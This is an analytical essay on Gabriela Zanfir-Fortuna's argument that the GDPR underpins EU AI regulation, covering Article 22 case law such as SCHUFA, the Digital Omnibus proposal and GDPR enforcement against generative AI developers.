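# Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna on how the GDPR and the EU AI Act interact

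## Zanfir-Fortuna's career, the two laws and her central claim

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna is a Romanian-trained data protection lawyer who leads global policy work at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington DC. Much of her writing concerns two EU regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the handling of personal data, whatever the technology, since May 2018. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems and models according to the risk they pose. Zanfir-Fortuna argues that the GDPR already covers much of what AI systems do with information about people, and that the AI Act adds to it rather than replacing it.

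### Career

She has worked on much the same subject since her doctorate, which she finished at the University of Craiova in 2013 with a thesis on the rights of the data subject, the legal term for the person the personal data are about. In Brussels she worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and advises on new legislation. According to *Gabriela Zanfir Fortuna*, a profile published by LSTS, the Brussels research group with which she is affiliated, she was on the team that advised the EU legislator while the GDPR was being drafted, and she also worked on enforcement and litigation. After moving to the United States, she served as EU policy counsel at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). FPF's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna* lists her as Vice President for Global Policy, a job that includes coordinating offices and partners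 in Brussels, Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a tax-exempt charity under US law. Its *Advisory Board* list includes privacy and policy staff from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and TikTok, alongside academics and people from advocacy groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse FPF's positions, but several of their employers have a direct stake in how the GDPR applies to AI. Under Zanfir-Fortuna's thesis, such companies remain bound by the GDPR, but they, or anyone else, could also use the thesis to argue that new AI rules duplicate old ones.

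### The GDPR, and the rights she wrote about

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data by automated means or in certain manual files. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and processing is any operation on that information, from collection to deletion. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller and is responsible for that use. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Organisations of any size and in any sector can be controllers, so a school that installs facial recognition is one, as is a platform that manages gig workers.

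A controller needs a legal ground for each use. Article 6 lists six, and companies mostly choose among consent, necessity for a contract with the person, and legitimate interests. The last allows a use without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The controller must also follow the principles in Article 5: use data for a stated purpose, collect no more than that purpose needs, keep the data accurate and secure, delete them when the purpose ends, treat people fairly and openly, and be able to prove all this.

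The rest of the protection lies in the rights that people hold against controllers. Zanfir-Fortuna wrote the chapters on five articles in the commentary on the GDPR that Oxford University Press published in 2020, under the editors Kuner, Docksey and Bygrave:

- Article 13 obliges a controller that collects data from a person to tell that person what it will do with them.
- Article 14 imposes a similar duty on a controller that got the data somewhere else.
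- Article 15 lets people ask whether a controller processes their data, obtain those data, and learn (among other things) who has received them.
- Article 21 lets people object. A controller that relies on legitimate interests must then stop, unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds for going on.
- Article 82 gives compensation for material or non-material damage that an infringement of the GDPR causes.

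The right of access in Article 15 matters most in practice, because the other rights are hard to use without it. For example, in January 2019 a man known as RW asked the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post who had received his data. The company eventually named categories of recipient, including advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties, but no individual recipient. Pitruzzella (2022) advised the Court of Justice of the EU in *RW v Österreichische Post AG* as Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes an answer before the judges rule. He reasoned that people who do not know the recipients cannot check whether the disclosures were lawful, or ask those recipients to correct or erase anything. He allowed exceptions where the recipients are not yet known, or where the controller shows that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In January 2023 the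 Court held that controllers must name the individual recipients. Grentzenberg and Harsdorf (2023) saw the ruling as part of a growing trend of reading Article 15 broadly.

Compensation is harder to obtain because the claimant has to show damage, an infringement and a causal link between them. The Advocate General's opinion in *Brillen Rottler*, CJEU (2026), concerns a man who signed up for a German company's newsletter, asked for access to his data and then sought compensation. The Advocate General proposed that a controller may refuse even a first request if it proves abusive intent, for instance that the person consented to the processing in order to make the request and then claim money. A public record of many earlier claims would not be proof by itself. But he also proposed that any infringement, such as a wrongful refusal of access, can justify compensation even when no processing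 caused the damage.

FPF says the Court of Justice has referred to Zanfir-Fortuna's scholarship on the GDPR, but it names no case. Neither of these opinions cites her, although both deal with articles she wrote about.

Independent data protection authorities in each member state enforce the GDPR. When a case crosses borders, the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment leads, and the others can object to its draft decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, settles disputes with binding decisions. Mustert (2024), in *The future of effective data protection enforcement*, found that this system works poorly. National procedural laws differ on which complaints are admissible and whether to open an investigation, a lead authority can exclude the others by withholding information, and several authorities say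 they lack resources. The EDPB cannot investigate cases itself. Mustert's paper appears in a volume that the EDPS published for its twentieth anniversary, in which Zanfir-Fortuna also made her central claim.

### The AI Act

The AI Act works differently because it comes from product-safety law. What matters is the kind of system and its use, whether or not the system handles personal data. Smuha (2024), in *The paramountcy of data protection law in the age of AI (Acts)*, complains that it treats AI systems "like washing machines or fridges", which need only meet a list of technical criteria. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop systems or models and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. They rise with the risk:

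- The Act bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and the building of facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images.
- Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and affix a CE mark. Some deployers (public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks and insurers) must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.
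- Systems that could deceive people, such as those that produce deepfakes, carry transparency duties.
- Providers of general-purpose AI models have duties of their own, which the European Commission enforces.

One organisation can easily fall under both laws. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer under the AI Act. It is also a controller under the GDPR, because it decides to run its customers' data through the system.

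### "Follow the (personal) data"

In *Follow the (personal) data*, Zanfir-Fortuna (2024) treats the AI Act as one of five laws that grew out of a programme the Commission announced in 2020, two years after the GDPR began to apply. The others are the Digital Services Act on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act on the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, and the Data Act and Data Governance Act, both on data sharing. She calls data protection law the cornerstone of them all.

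She begins by pointing out that the GDPR covers any operation on personal data by any kind of organisation, so a law about platforms, data sharing or AI will usually also regulate organisations that are controllers under the GDPR. For example, the Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people using sensitive data, and any platform that profiles people is a controller. The AI Act's rules on scoring people and on live facial recognition also cover practices that use personal data.

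The argument rests mainly on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, because overlap alone would show only that two laws apply at once. Ordinary EU legislation has to comply with the Charter. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a directive on retaining telecommunications data interfered with Article 8 "because it provides for the processing of personal data". The directive lacked clear limits on access and use, and the Court annulled all of it, eight years after its adoption. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about a directive on airline passenger records, the Court confirmed this approach and added that there can be an interference even if the information is not sensitive and nobody suffered inconvenience. The Court upheld that directive because it found the safeguards consistent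 with the Charter.

Zanfir-Fortuna infers that the new digital laws interfere with Article 8 wherever they require someone to process personal data, so each such provision needs clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards. Her examples include the duty of very large platforms to give researchers access to data, and Article 10(5) of the AI Act, on using sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. She expects challenges before the Court but does not judge whether it would strike down any provision. She goes a little too far in calling Article 10(5) an obligation, because the wording that Smuha quotes is that providers "may exceptionally process" such data. A permission is a lesser intrusion than a duty, but her inference can survive because a law that permits processing arguably still provides for it.

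The Charter ranks above the AI Act, but the GDPR has the same rank as the AI Act because both are regulations. Any priority for the GDPR therefore has to come from the text of the newer laws, and Zanfir-Fortuna finds such text in all five. The Digital Services Act, the Data Act and the Data Governance Act apply "without prejudice" to EU data protection law. The Digital Markets Act has similar words only in a recital, which is part of its explanatory preamble, but it also requires gatekeepers to comply with the GDPR when carrying out their main obligations. The AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, a phrase she considers more evasive.

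Zanfir-Fortuna's argument ends with the regulators. The Charter and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both require independent authorities to oversee compliance with data protection rules, and the GDPR gives that task to the data protection authorities. Most of the new laws let member states choose other regulators or hand enforcement to the Commission, the EU's executive. The clearest exception is the Data Act, which keeps data protection authorities responsible wherever the protection of personal data is at stake. Under the AI Act, data protection authorities supervise a few types of high-risk system, mainly in law enforcement, and receive notice when police use live biometric identification. She contrasts this arrangement with a July 2023 judgment involving Meta, in which the Court ruled that a competition authority examining a company's GDPR compliance must consult the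 data protection authorities and cannot depart from what they have already decided.

This is the weakest part of the argument, at least as a description. She writes that the authorities "remain at the core" of protecting people, but by her own account the legislature gave them a "fairly marginal role". She thinks the Charter calls for them to have a central place, but even that is open to doubt. As she notes, the Charter and the Treaty require independence without specifying which authority must have it, so a different regulator might satisfy them if it were independent enough.

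Much of her supporting material comes from the EDPS, her former employer and the publisher of the book. She acknowledges this and names its opinions and statements as a main source, alongside the case law. In 2017 the EDPS urged the EU to avoid proposals that would upset the balance in the GDPR. In 2020 it told the Commission that the GDPR already "fully reflects" the requirements of transparency, traceability and human oversight that the Commission wanted for AI. The EDPB warned in 2021 that the new proposals would harm fundamental rights and create legal uncertainty unless they were amended. These documents are good evidence of what the regulators feared, but weaker evidence that they were right, because the regulators were also defending their own powers. The steps in her argument about scope, the Charter and precedence rest on statutes and judgments, so they would stand without these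 documents. The step about regulators relies more on them.

### Support from Smuha

Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, wrote the chapter that follows Zanfir-Fortuna's. She also concludes that data protection law remains paramount, but is more doubtful about how far the AI Act rests on it. The Act's main legal basis is the Treaty article on the internal market. The Treaty's data protection article supports only the rules on three law enforcement uses: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and risk assessments of individuals. Although this makes the Act formally a market law, Smuha argues that data protection is also present in its reasoning. The preamble justifies the ban on scraping facial images partly by the right to privacy, and the safeguards for police use of biometric identification on recorded material reflect earlier judgments of the Court.

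She describes the two laws as complementary, with the AI Act filling gaps that the GDPR left. The history supports her, since policymakers at first cited the GDPR as a reason not to legislate on AI, then changed their minds in 2019 after a series of scandals and advice from the Commission's expert group. Some of the Act's protections also cover people whom data protection law does not. For example, any "affected person" has a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, even if the system never used their data. This example would contradict Zanfir-Fortuna's claim that the GDPR is a cornerstone if she had not limited it to rules involving personal data.

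A system can in principle satisfy the AI Act and still be unlawful under the GDPR, but Smuha's main worry is that judges may hesitate to rule against a system that the legislature has listed as high-risk and therefore regulated. She also thinks the claimant's burden of proof will be very high. A member state that bans such a system could face a challenge from the provider, because the Act generally stops states from setting stricter rules. The GDPR's formal precedence may therefore have less effect in practice than Zanfir-Fortuna's survey of clauses suggests.

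Smuha also uses data protection law as a standard for criticising the Act. The EDPB and the EDPS had asked for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public spaces and a near-complete ban on emotion recognition. The final text makes exceptions for police use of live biometric identification, and it bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The legislature also declined the two bodies' request to make data protection authorities the default supervisors of the AI Act. Smuha argues that these omissions make data protection law more important, since people will have to rely on it where the Act does not protect them.

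### Critics of the GDPR's reach

Czarnocki (2025), in *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, objects to the breadth from which Zanfir-Fortuna starts. He wrote the brief for the Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, and he advises data and AI start-ups. He thinks the law should concentrate on "data power", the ability to profile and manipulate people that comes from controlling data, AI systems and online platforms together. He draws on the legal scholar Orla Lynskey's 2019 work on data power and cites her later article on the problems of consent. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act aim at companies with such power. He argues that the GDPR and the AI Act, by contrast, burden everyone and may even favour large companies, which can afford to comply.

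He also doubts that the GDPR protects people well where it does apply. People consent to uses they cannot foresee, and firms further down a chain of processors no longer know the context in which the data was first collected. He is equally critical of legitimate interests, because controllers need not disclose how they weighed their own interests against the person's. That criticism is fair for people who never object, but once someone does, Article 21 puts the burden on the controller. Czarnocki offers little evidence for his claim that the two laws hold back European start-ups, and gives no figures for compliance costs or lost investment.

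His remedy is a "duty of loyalty", which would oblige anyone who processes data to act in the best interests of the people affected, with stricter demands on those who hold more power. The idea comes from the American scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who both sit on FPF's advisory board. With that duty in the GDPR, he would repeal the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models and keep its bans and transparency duties. He rejects the GDPR in its present form, but he would rely on data protection law to regulate AI more than Zanfir-Fortuna does. He justifies this by saying that all AI research and development involves personal data. That claim is too broad, because a model trained only on readings from factory machines need not involve any. His proposal to extend the duty to systems trained without EU citizens' data would cover part of that gap, but it would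 stretch data protection law even further.

The chapter just before Zanfir-Fortuna's in the EDPS volume makes a complaint from the opposite direction. *‘A clear imbalance between the data subject and the controller’* (2024) compares data-hungry business models to fossil fuels and calls guardrails that let companies carry on as before "hopelessly insufficient". It proposes that data protection and competition authorities work together to disperse data power and break up dominant business models. On that view, the companies' conduct might change very little even if Zanfir-Fortuna is right about which law comes first.

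## How the GDPR governs automated decisions

Most of the GDPR applies to automated decisions as it does to any other use of personal data. Article 22 adds a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Since 2022, Zanfir-Fortuna and her colleagues at FPF have argued that the rest of the GDPR still protects people when a decision falls outside Article 22.

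### What Article 22 says

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

- There must be a decision about the person. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. It often involves profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, but it need not. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) gives the example of a speeding fine that depends only on a camera's evidence.
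- The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's contract is a legal effect, and software that rejects job applicants can affect them just as significantly.

ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?* (2022), which reprints the introduction to an FPF report, traces the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to a French law of the late 1970s. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained a similar rule, but authorities rarely enforced it.

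Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Explicit consent is a stricter standard than ordinary consent, and a signed statement is one way to meet it. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, the controller needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

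These exceptions do not replace the general legal grounds in Article 6, so a controller needs one of each. Legitimate interests is a ground under Article 6 but not an exception under Article 22. A company can therefore rely on legitimate interests to analyse customer data, but it also needs an Article 22 exception to let software refuse a customer credit.

The controller must also tell people that it makes such decisions, explain the likely consequences, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can ask for the same information under the right of access in Article 15.

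### What courts and regulators had decided by 2022

In May 2022, Sebastião Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna published *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a Future of Privacy Forum study of how authorities had applied these rules. They used 19 court rulings and more than 50 enforcement decisions, opinions and guidance documents from regulators. These came from 18 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and the EDPS. They used only publicly available documents issued up to April 2022, and filled in the facts from press releases, annual reports and media stories. Many of the cases concerned schools and universities, gig workers, credit scoring, or welfare and tax fraud.

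Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even when a human is involved. The EDPB does not count token human involvement. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* lists what authorities examine: whether the human has the authority and competence to change the outcome, the organisation's internal procedures, and how it trains its staff. One example is a Portuguese university that monitored exams with proctoring software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* explains that the person involved needs both the power to make the final decision and clear instructions or training on when to follow the software's recommendation.

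The Amsterdam District Court set out the fullest test for "similarly significant" effects in March 2021, when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court considered how sensitive the data or inferences were, whether the effects were temporary or lasting, whether they influenced the drivers' conduct, and how much money was at stake. Ola's software decided that certain rides were invalid and deducted money from drivers' earnings. The court held that this was an automated decision under Article 22 and ordered Ola to explain the logic. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

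Uber did better at first, when the court found that Article 22 did not apply to the fraud detection system that had led to the deactivation of drivers' accounts, because the system involved meaningful human intervention. Uber still had to disclose the data behind the fraud allegations and data on the drivers' individual ratings, as Fountain Court Chambers reported, because the ordinary right of access covered both.

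The study separates two transparency duties. A privacy notice must describe in advance how a system generally works, while a person who requests access must be given an explanation of the individual decision. In two Austrian cases and one Icelandic case about credit or marketing scores, regulators ordered companies to disclose the factors they had used, how each affected the score, and why the person had received that score. Most authorities required this detail only for decisions covered by Article 22. In the marketing case, the Austrian regulator did not limit the requirement to those decisions. The GDPR's wording gives this approach some support, since it requires the information "at least in those cases".

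### Protection outside Article 22

The study's main conclusion is that the GDPR as a whole covers automated decisions, including the many that do not meet all of Article 22's conditions. The clearest example is a Hungarian decision of February 2022 against Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse recordings of customers' calls for keywords and signs of emotion. According to the law firm CMS, the software ranked the calls and recommended which customers to prioritise, and staff could replay the calls in it for up to 45 days. The regulator did not assess the system under Article 22, because it considered that the software made no direct decisions and only gave the bank and its employees a basis for further action.

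The regulator nevertheless fined the bank about €653,000, the highest GDPR fine in Hungary at the time, and gave it 60 days to comply. It found that the bank had no valid legal ground, had not informed its customers properly, had used the recordings for an incompatible purpose and had infringed the right to object. Authorities in France and Sweden likewise stopped schools from using facial recognition at the gates or to record attendance. They did not examine Article 22, but they found that the schools had no valid legal ground and that the technology was neither necessary nor proportionate.

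These cases support the conclusion, but the two kinds of protection differ. Although the bank's customers benefited from a regulator's order to change the system, they did not gain the right to have a human reconsider how the software had ranked them, because that right comes with Article 22. For someone who has lost a job or a loan, the right to contest the decision may matter more than a fine against the company.

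A collection of decided cases also cannot show how often the law works. It leaves out complaints that regulators rejected or settled without publishing anything, and people who never found out that a decision about them was automated. The study omits twelve countries of the European Economic Area and mixes binding judgments with guidance, which carries less weight. According to the study, authorities have "effectively applied" the GDPR to protect people, and the cases show that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

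In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding in Uber's favour. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the court held that the human reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The judgment strengthens the study's point about token human involvement, but it also removes one of the study's best-known examples of a decision outside Article 22.

### "The Thin Red Line"

Katerina Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Barros Vale developed the argument in *The thin red line* (2023), an article in *Computer Law & Security Review*. It won the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà Award for the best academic article on data protection that year. The first part examines how European regulators have enforced the GDPR against automated decisions, and concludes that they have used the law's general principles, rights and duties to protect people even when a decision was not solely automated.

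The second part looks for similar protection in the data protection laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the results in its award notice, *FPF Paper, "The Thin Red Line …," Receives the Council of Europe's* (2023). All the countries except Colombia have a specific provision on automated decisions. All six laws are broad enough to cover automated processing whether or not a human is involved, and have strong transparency and fairness requirements.

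When the authors received the award, Zanfir-Fortuna said that these existing duties were "more pressing than possible future AI legislation", since they already applied to AI systems. That was a fair point in June 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The evidence is stronger for Europe than for the other six countries because it comes from enforcement. For the other countries, it comes mainly from what their laws provide, and even broad laws may protect few people if they aren't enforced.

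### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a private company that sells information on people's creditworthiness to German banks and other businesses. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to calculate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

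SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

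In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court considered three conditions. First, "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation. Second, SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and fully automated. Third, the score itself significantly affects the person, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

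The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The ruling closes this gap and makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve decisions that simply follow the score.

The ruling's scope depends heavily on the word "strongly", which the Court did not define further. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. A lender that weighs a score against several other factors may well fall outside the ruling. This is awkward for scoring companies, because whether Article 22 applies to them depends partly on what their customers do.

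Where Article 22 applies, scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided an exception, because the relevant section regulates using scores but not producing them. The Court of Justice left that question to the national court. It added that national law cannot set aside the GDPR's general principles and legal grounds, or fix in advance how companies must weigh their interests against a person's.

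Mondaq's *Landmark EU ruling declares automated scoring systems using personal data unlawful* reports Zanfir-Fortuna's view, given soon after the ruling, that the GDPR prohibits automated decisions with substantial effects on people's lives and that companies can no longer rely on legitimate interests for scoring. The judgment clearly supports the first point, but the second is too broad, at least as Mondaq paraphrases it. Although legitimate interests cannot serve as an exception under Article 22, the ruling does not affect scores that play only a minor part in a decision. Even for decisive scores, the Court mentions legitimate interests as a likely Article 6 ground if national law authorises the scoring.

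The CJEU's reasoning on credit scoring could apply well beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority pointed out that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions in a similar way, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI* (2023). In France, the family benefits agency scores 13.8 million households for fraud risk every month and uses the results to start home inspections. Bastien Le Querrec of the campaign group La Quadrature du Net argued that the ruling should cover this scoring too, unless French law specifically authorises it.

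German courts have since ruled against SCHUFA itself. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bamberg found in March 2025 that an earlier version of SCHUFA's automated scoring was unlawful. The Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 in damages to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

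After SCHUFA, more scoring companies owed people an explanation, but it was unclear what the explanation had to include. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna had listed this as an open question in 2022, when an Austrian court had just referred it to the Court of Justice. In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough.

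The agency told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the CJEU's judgment, this information even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the agency's disclosure sufficient. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also thought the agency should provide a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months so that she could check the result.

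The Court of Justice set a different standard in February 2025. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests that the controller could say how far different data would have changed the result. Providing only the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the controller claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

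This standard is more useful to most people than a formula. If CK had learned that the agency marked her down for an old address, she could have corrected it. But a short explanation is harder to check, which matters because what the agency told CK did not fit the result. In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) ask whether the ruling improves transparency. Privacy Laws & Business notes that the Court did not say how controllers should describe their "procedure and principles". Describing them will be hardest for models that combine hundreds of factors, where changing one factor may have no clear effect by itself.

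Two more cases were pending in October 2025. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, a court asks whether consumers can demand an explanation of the algorithm behind their phone bills, and whether judges can require the source code. *Rowicz* concerns the software that assigns judges to cases in Poland. Both references draw on the AI Act.

### Prohibition or right?

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right that people must invoke. A prohibition would mean that a company breaks the law as soon as it uses a system covered by the article, even if nobody complains, unless an exception applies. If Article 22 is only a right, the company may use the system but must be able to decide in another way for anyone who asks.

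Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, argued that Article 22 creates a right rather than a prohibition, although they acknowledged that most scholars disagreed. The wording supports their reading, since the article uses the word "right" and appears among the data subject's other rights. They also relied on the article's purpose and its connection with the proposed AI Act. Their best argument is the practical one that, under a prohibition, regulators can fine a company even if the decision did no harm. For example, a bank that automatically approves a loan could be in breach even if the customer is happy with the decision.

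Supporters of a prohibition point out that the European Parliament had proposed a right to "object" to profiling, but the final text dropped that word. This suggests that people do not have to act themselves. Regulators took this view in their guidelines, and so did courts in Austria and the Netherlands, though without explaining why. A stronger reason is that many people do not know that software has made a decision about them, so a right they have to invoke would be of little use to them.

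The Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that Article 22 "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that a person does not need to invoke it. The Court gave only brief reasons, mainly the article's list of exceptions and the aim of protecting people from the risks of automated processing. The ruling confirmed the reading that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna had used in 2022. National courts must follow this reading unless the EU changes the text.

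### The proposal to rewrite the article

The European Commission proposed to do that in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. The new wording would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22, and its main practical effect would have been on contracts. At present, a regulator can argue that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made it. The proposal would have allowed the decision "regardless of whether" a human could make it, which would have helped lenders in particular after SCHUFA.

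In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys described this as a clarification that left the prohibition and the safeguards intact, and expected it to pass. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Kennedys is right that people would have kept the right to human review. But the contract exception would have become much wider, because a company could almost always say that it needs to assess a customer before signing a contract. This would have weakened the prohibition in practice.

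Kennedys' prediction now looks doubtful. In February, the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the Council's draft. By June the package was on its way to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which criticised the Council for moving much of the planned reform into recitals and EDPB guidance. Parliament could still try to restore the amendment, but the Council would have to agree.

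## How the GDPR applies to generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images and other material on request. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are trained on huge collections of text, much of it copied from public websites and full of personal data. A developer that gathers this text to train a model is therefore a controller before anyone uses the chatbot.

Zanfir-Fortuna made this argument to AI researchers in February 2024, in her keynote "Unregulated? Think Again" at the Privacy Preserving AI workshop in Vancouver. She said the public was watching summits debate "vague future AI governance frameworks" while privacy regulators were already acting. Italy had stopped ChatGPT for a month in 2023, and authorities in Canada, South Korea, Japan, Brazil, Poland and the US had then announced investigations. In October 2023 the Global Privacy Assembly, which brings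 together more than 130 authorities, adopted a resolution on how principles such as data minimisation apply to generative AI. In an article for FPF that year, she had already described data protection authorities as generative AI's de facto regulators.

These examples show that regulators thought their laws applied, which was her main point. But an investigation does not settle whether a company has broken the law, and very few of these cases in Europe reached a decision on that question.

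### The ChatGPT case in Italy

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and set conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used in training.

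The Garante continued its investigation and, in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), announced that December, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the Garante, had explained its use of data poorly, had no system for checking users' ages and had not run the campaign required in 2023. It also found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal ground for training before training began. This last finding leaves open whether a developer that chose a ground in advance could lawfully train on the same text.

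OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide, because the Irish authority had become the lead authority on 15 February 2024, when it recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. The Garante had sent the Irish authority the infringements it considered still under way and kept those it considered finished, but the court found no legal basis for that distinction. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first one has already made a final decision. The judgment does not address whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully.

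A cut-off at the final decision is easy to apply, and the court noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that the court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot punish that conduct, no other authority can either. The commentary gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an office in the EU shortly before the first fine. The objection is persuasive, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU.

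The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a decision by March 2026. Regulators achieved more without final decisions. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI had added an age check and the opt-out from training. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year. That August it went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

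These episodes support Zanfir-Fortuna's keynote better than the fine does, because data protection law led companies to change their products. But they give other developers little guidance, since a negotiated change sets no precedent.

### Collection and training

In *2026* (2026), a Future of Privacy Forum essay on the year ahead, Zanfir-Fortuna writes that it is largely accepted that training a language model involves processing personal data. The developer must then follow the GDPR's principles, including purpose limitation and data minimisation, and inform people under Article 14. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the developer must publish the information instead.

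A developer also needs a legal ground for processing personal data. It cannot ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, and most of them have no contract with it, which leaves legitimate interests. In 2018 Zanfir-Fortuna and Teresa Troester-Falk wrote a report on this ground for FPF and the compliance company Nymity, collecting cases in which European courts and data protection authorities had accepted or rejected it. The cases showed that the outcome depended on the facts and on the controller's safeguards, and that the ground was neither a loophole nor a last resort. They dealt with matters such as employee monitoring and fraud prevention, where the controller usually knew whose data it held, whereas a developer that scrapes the web usually does not.

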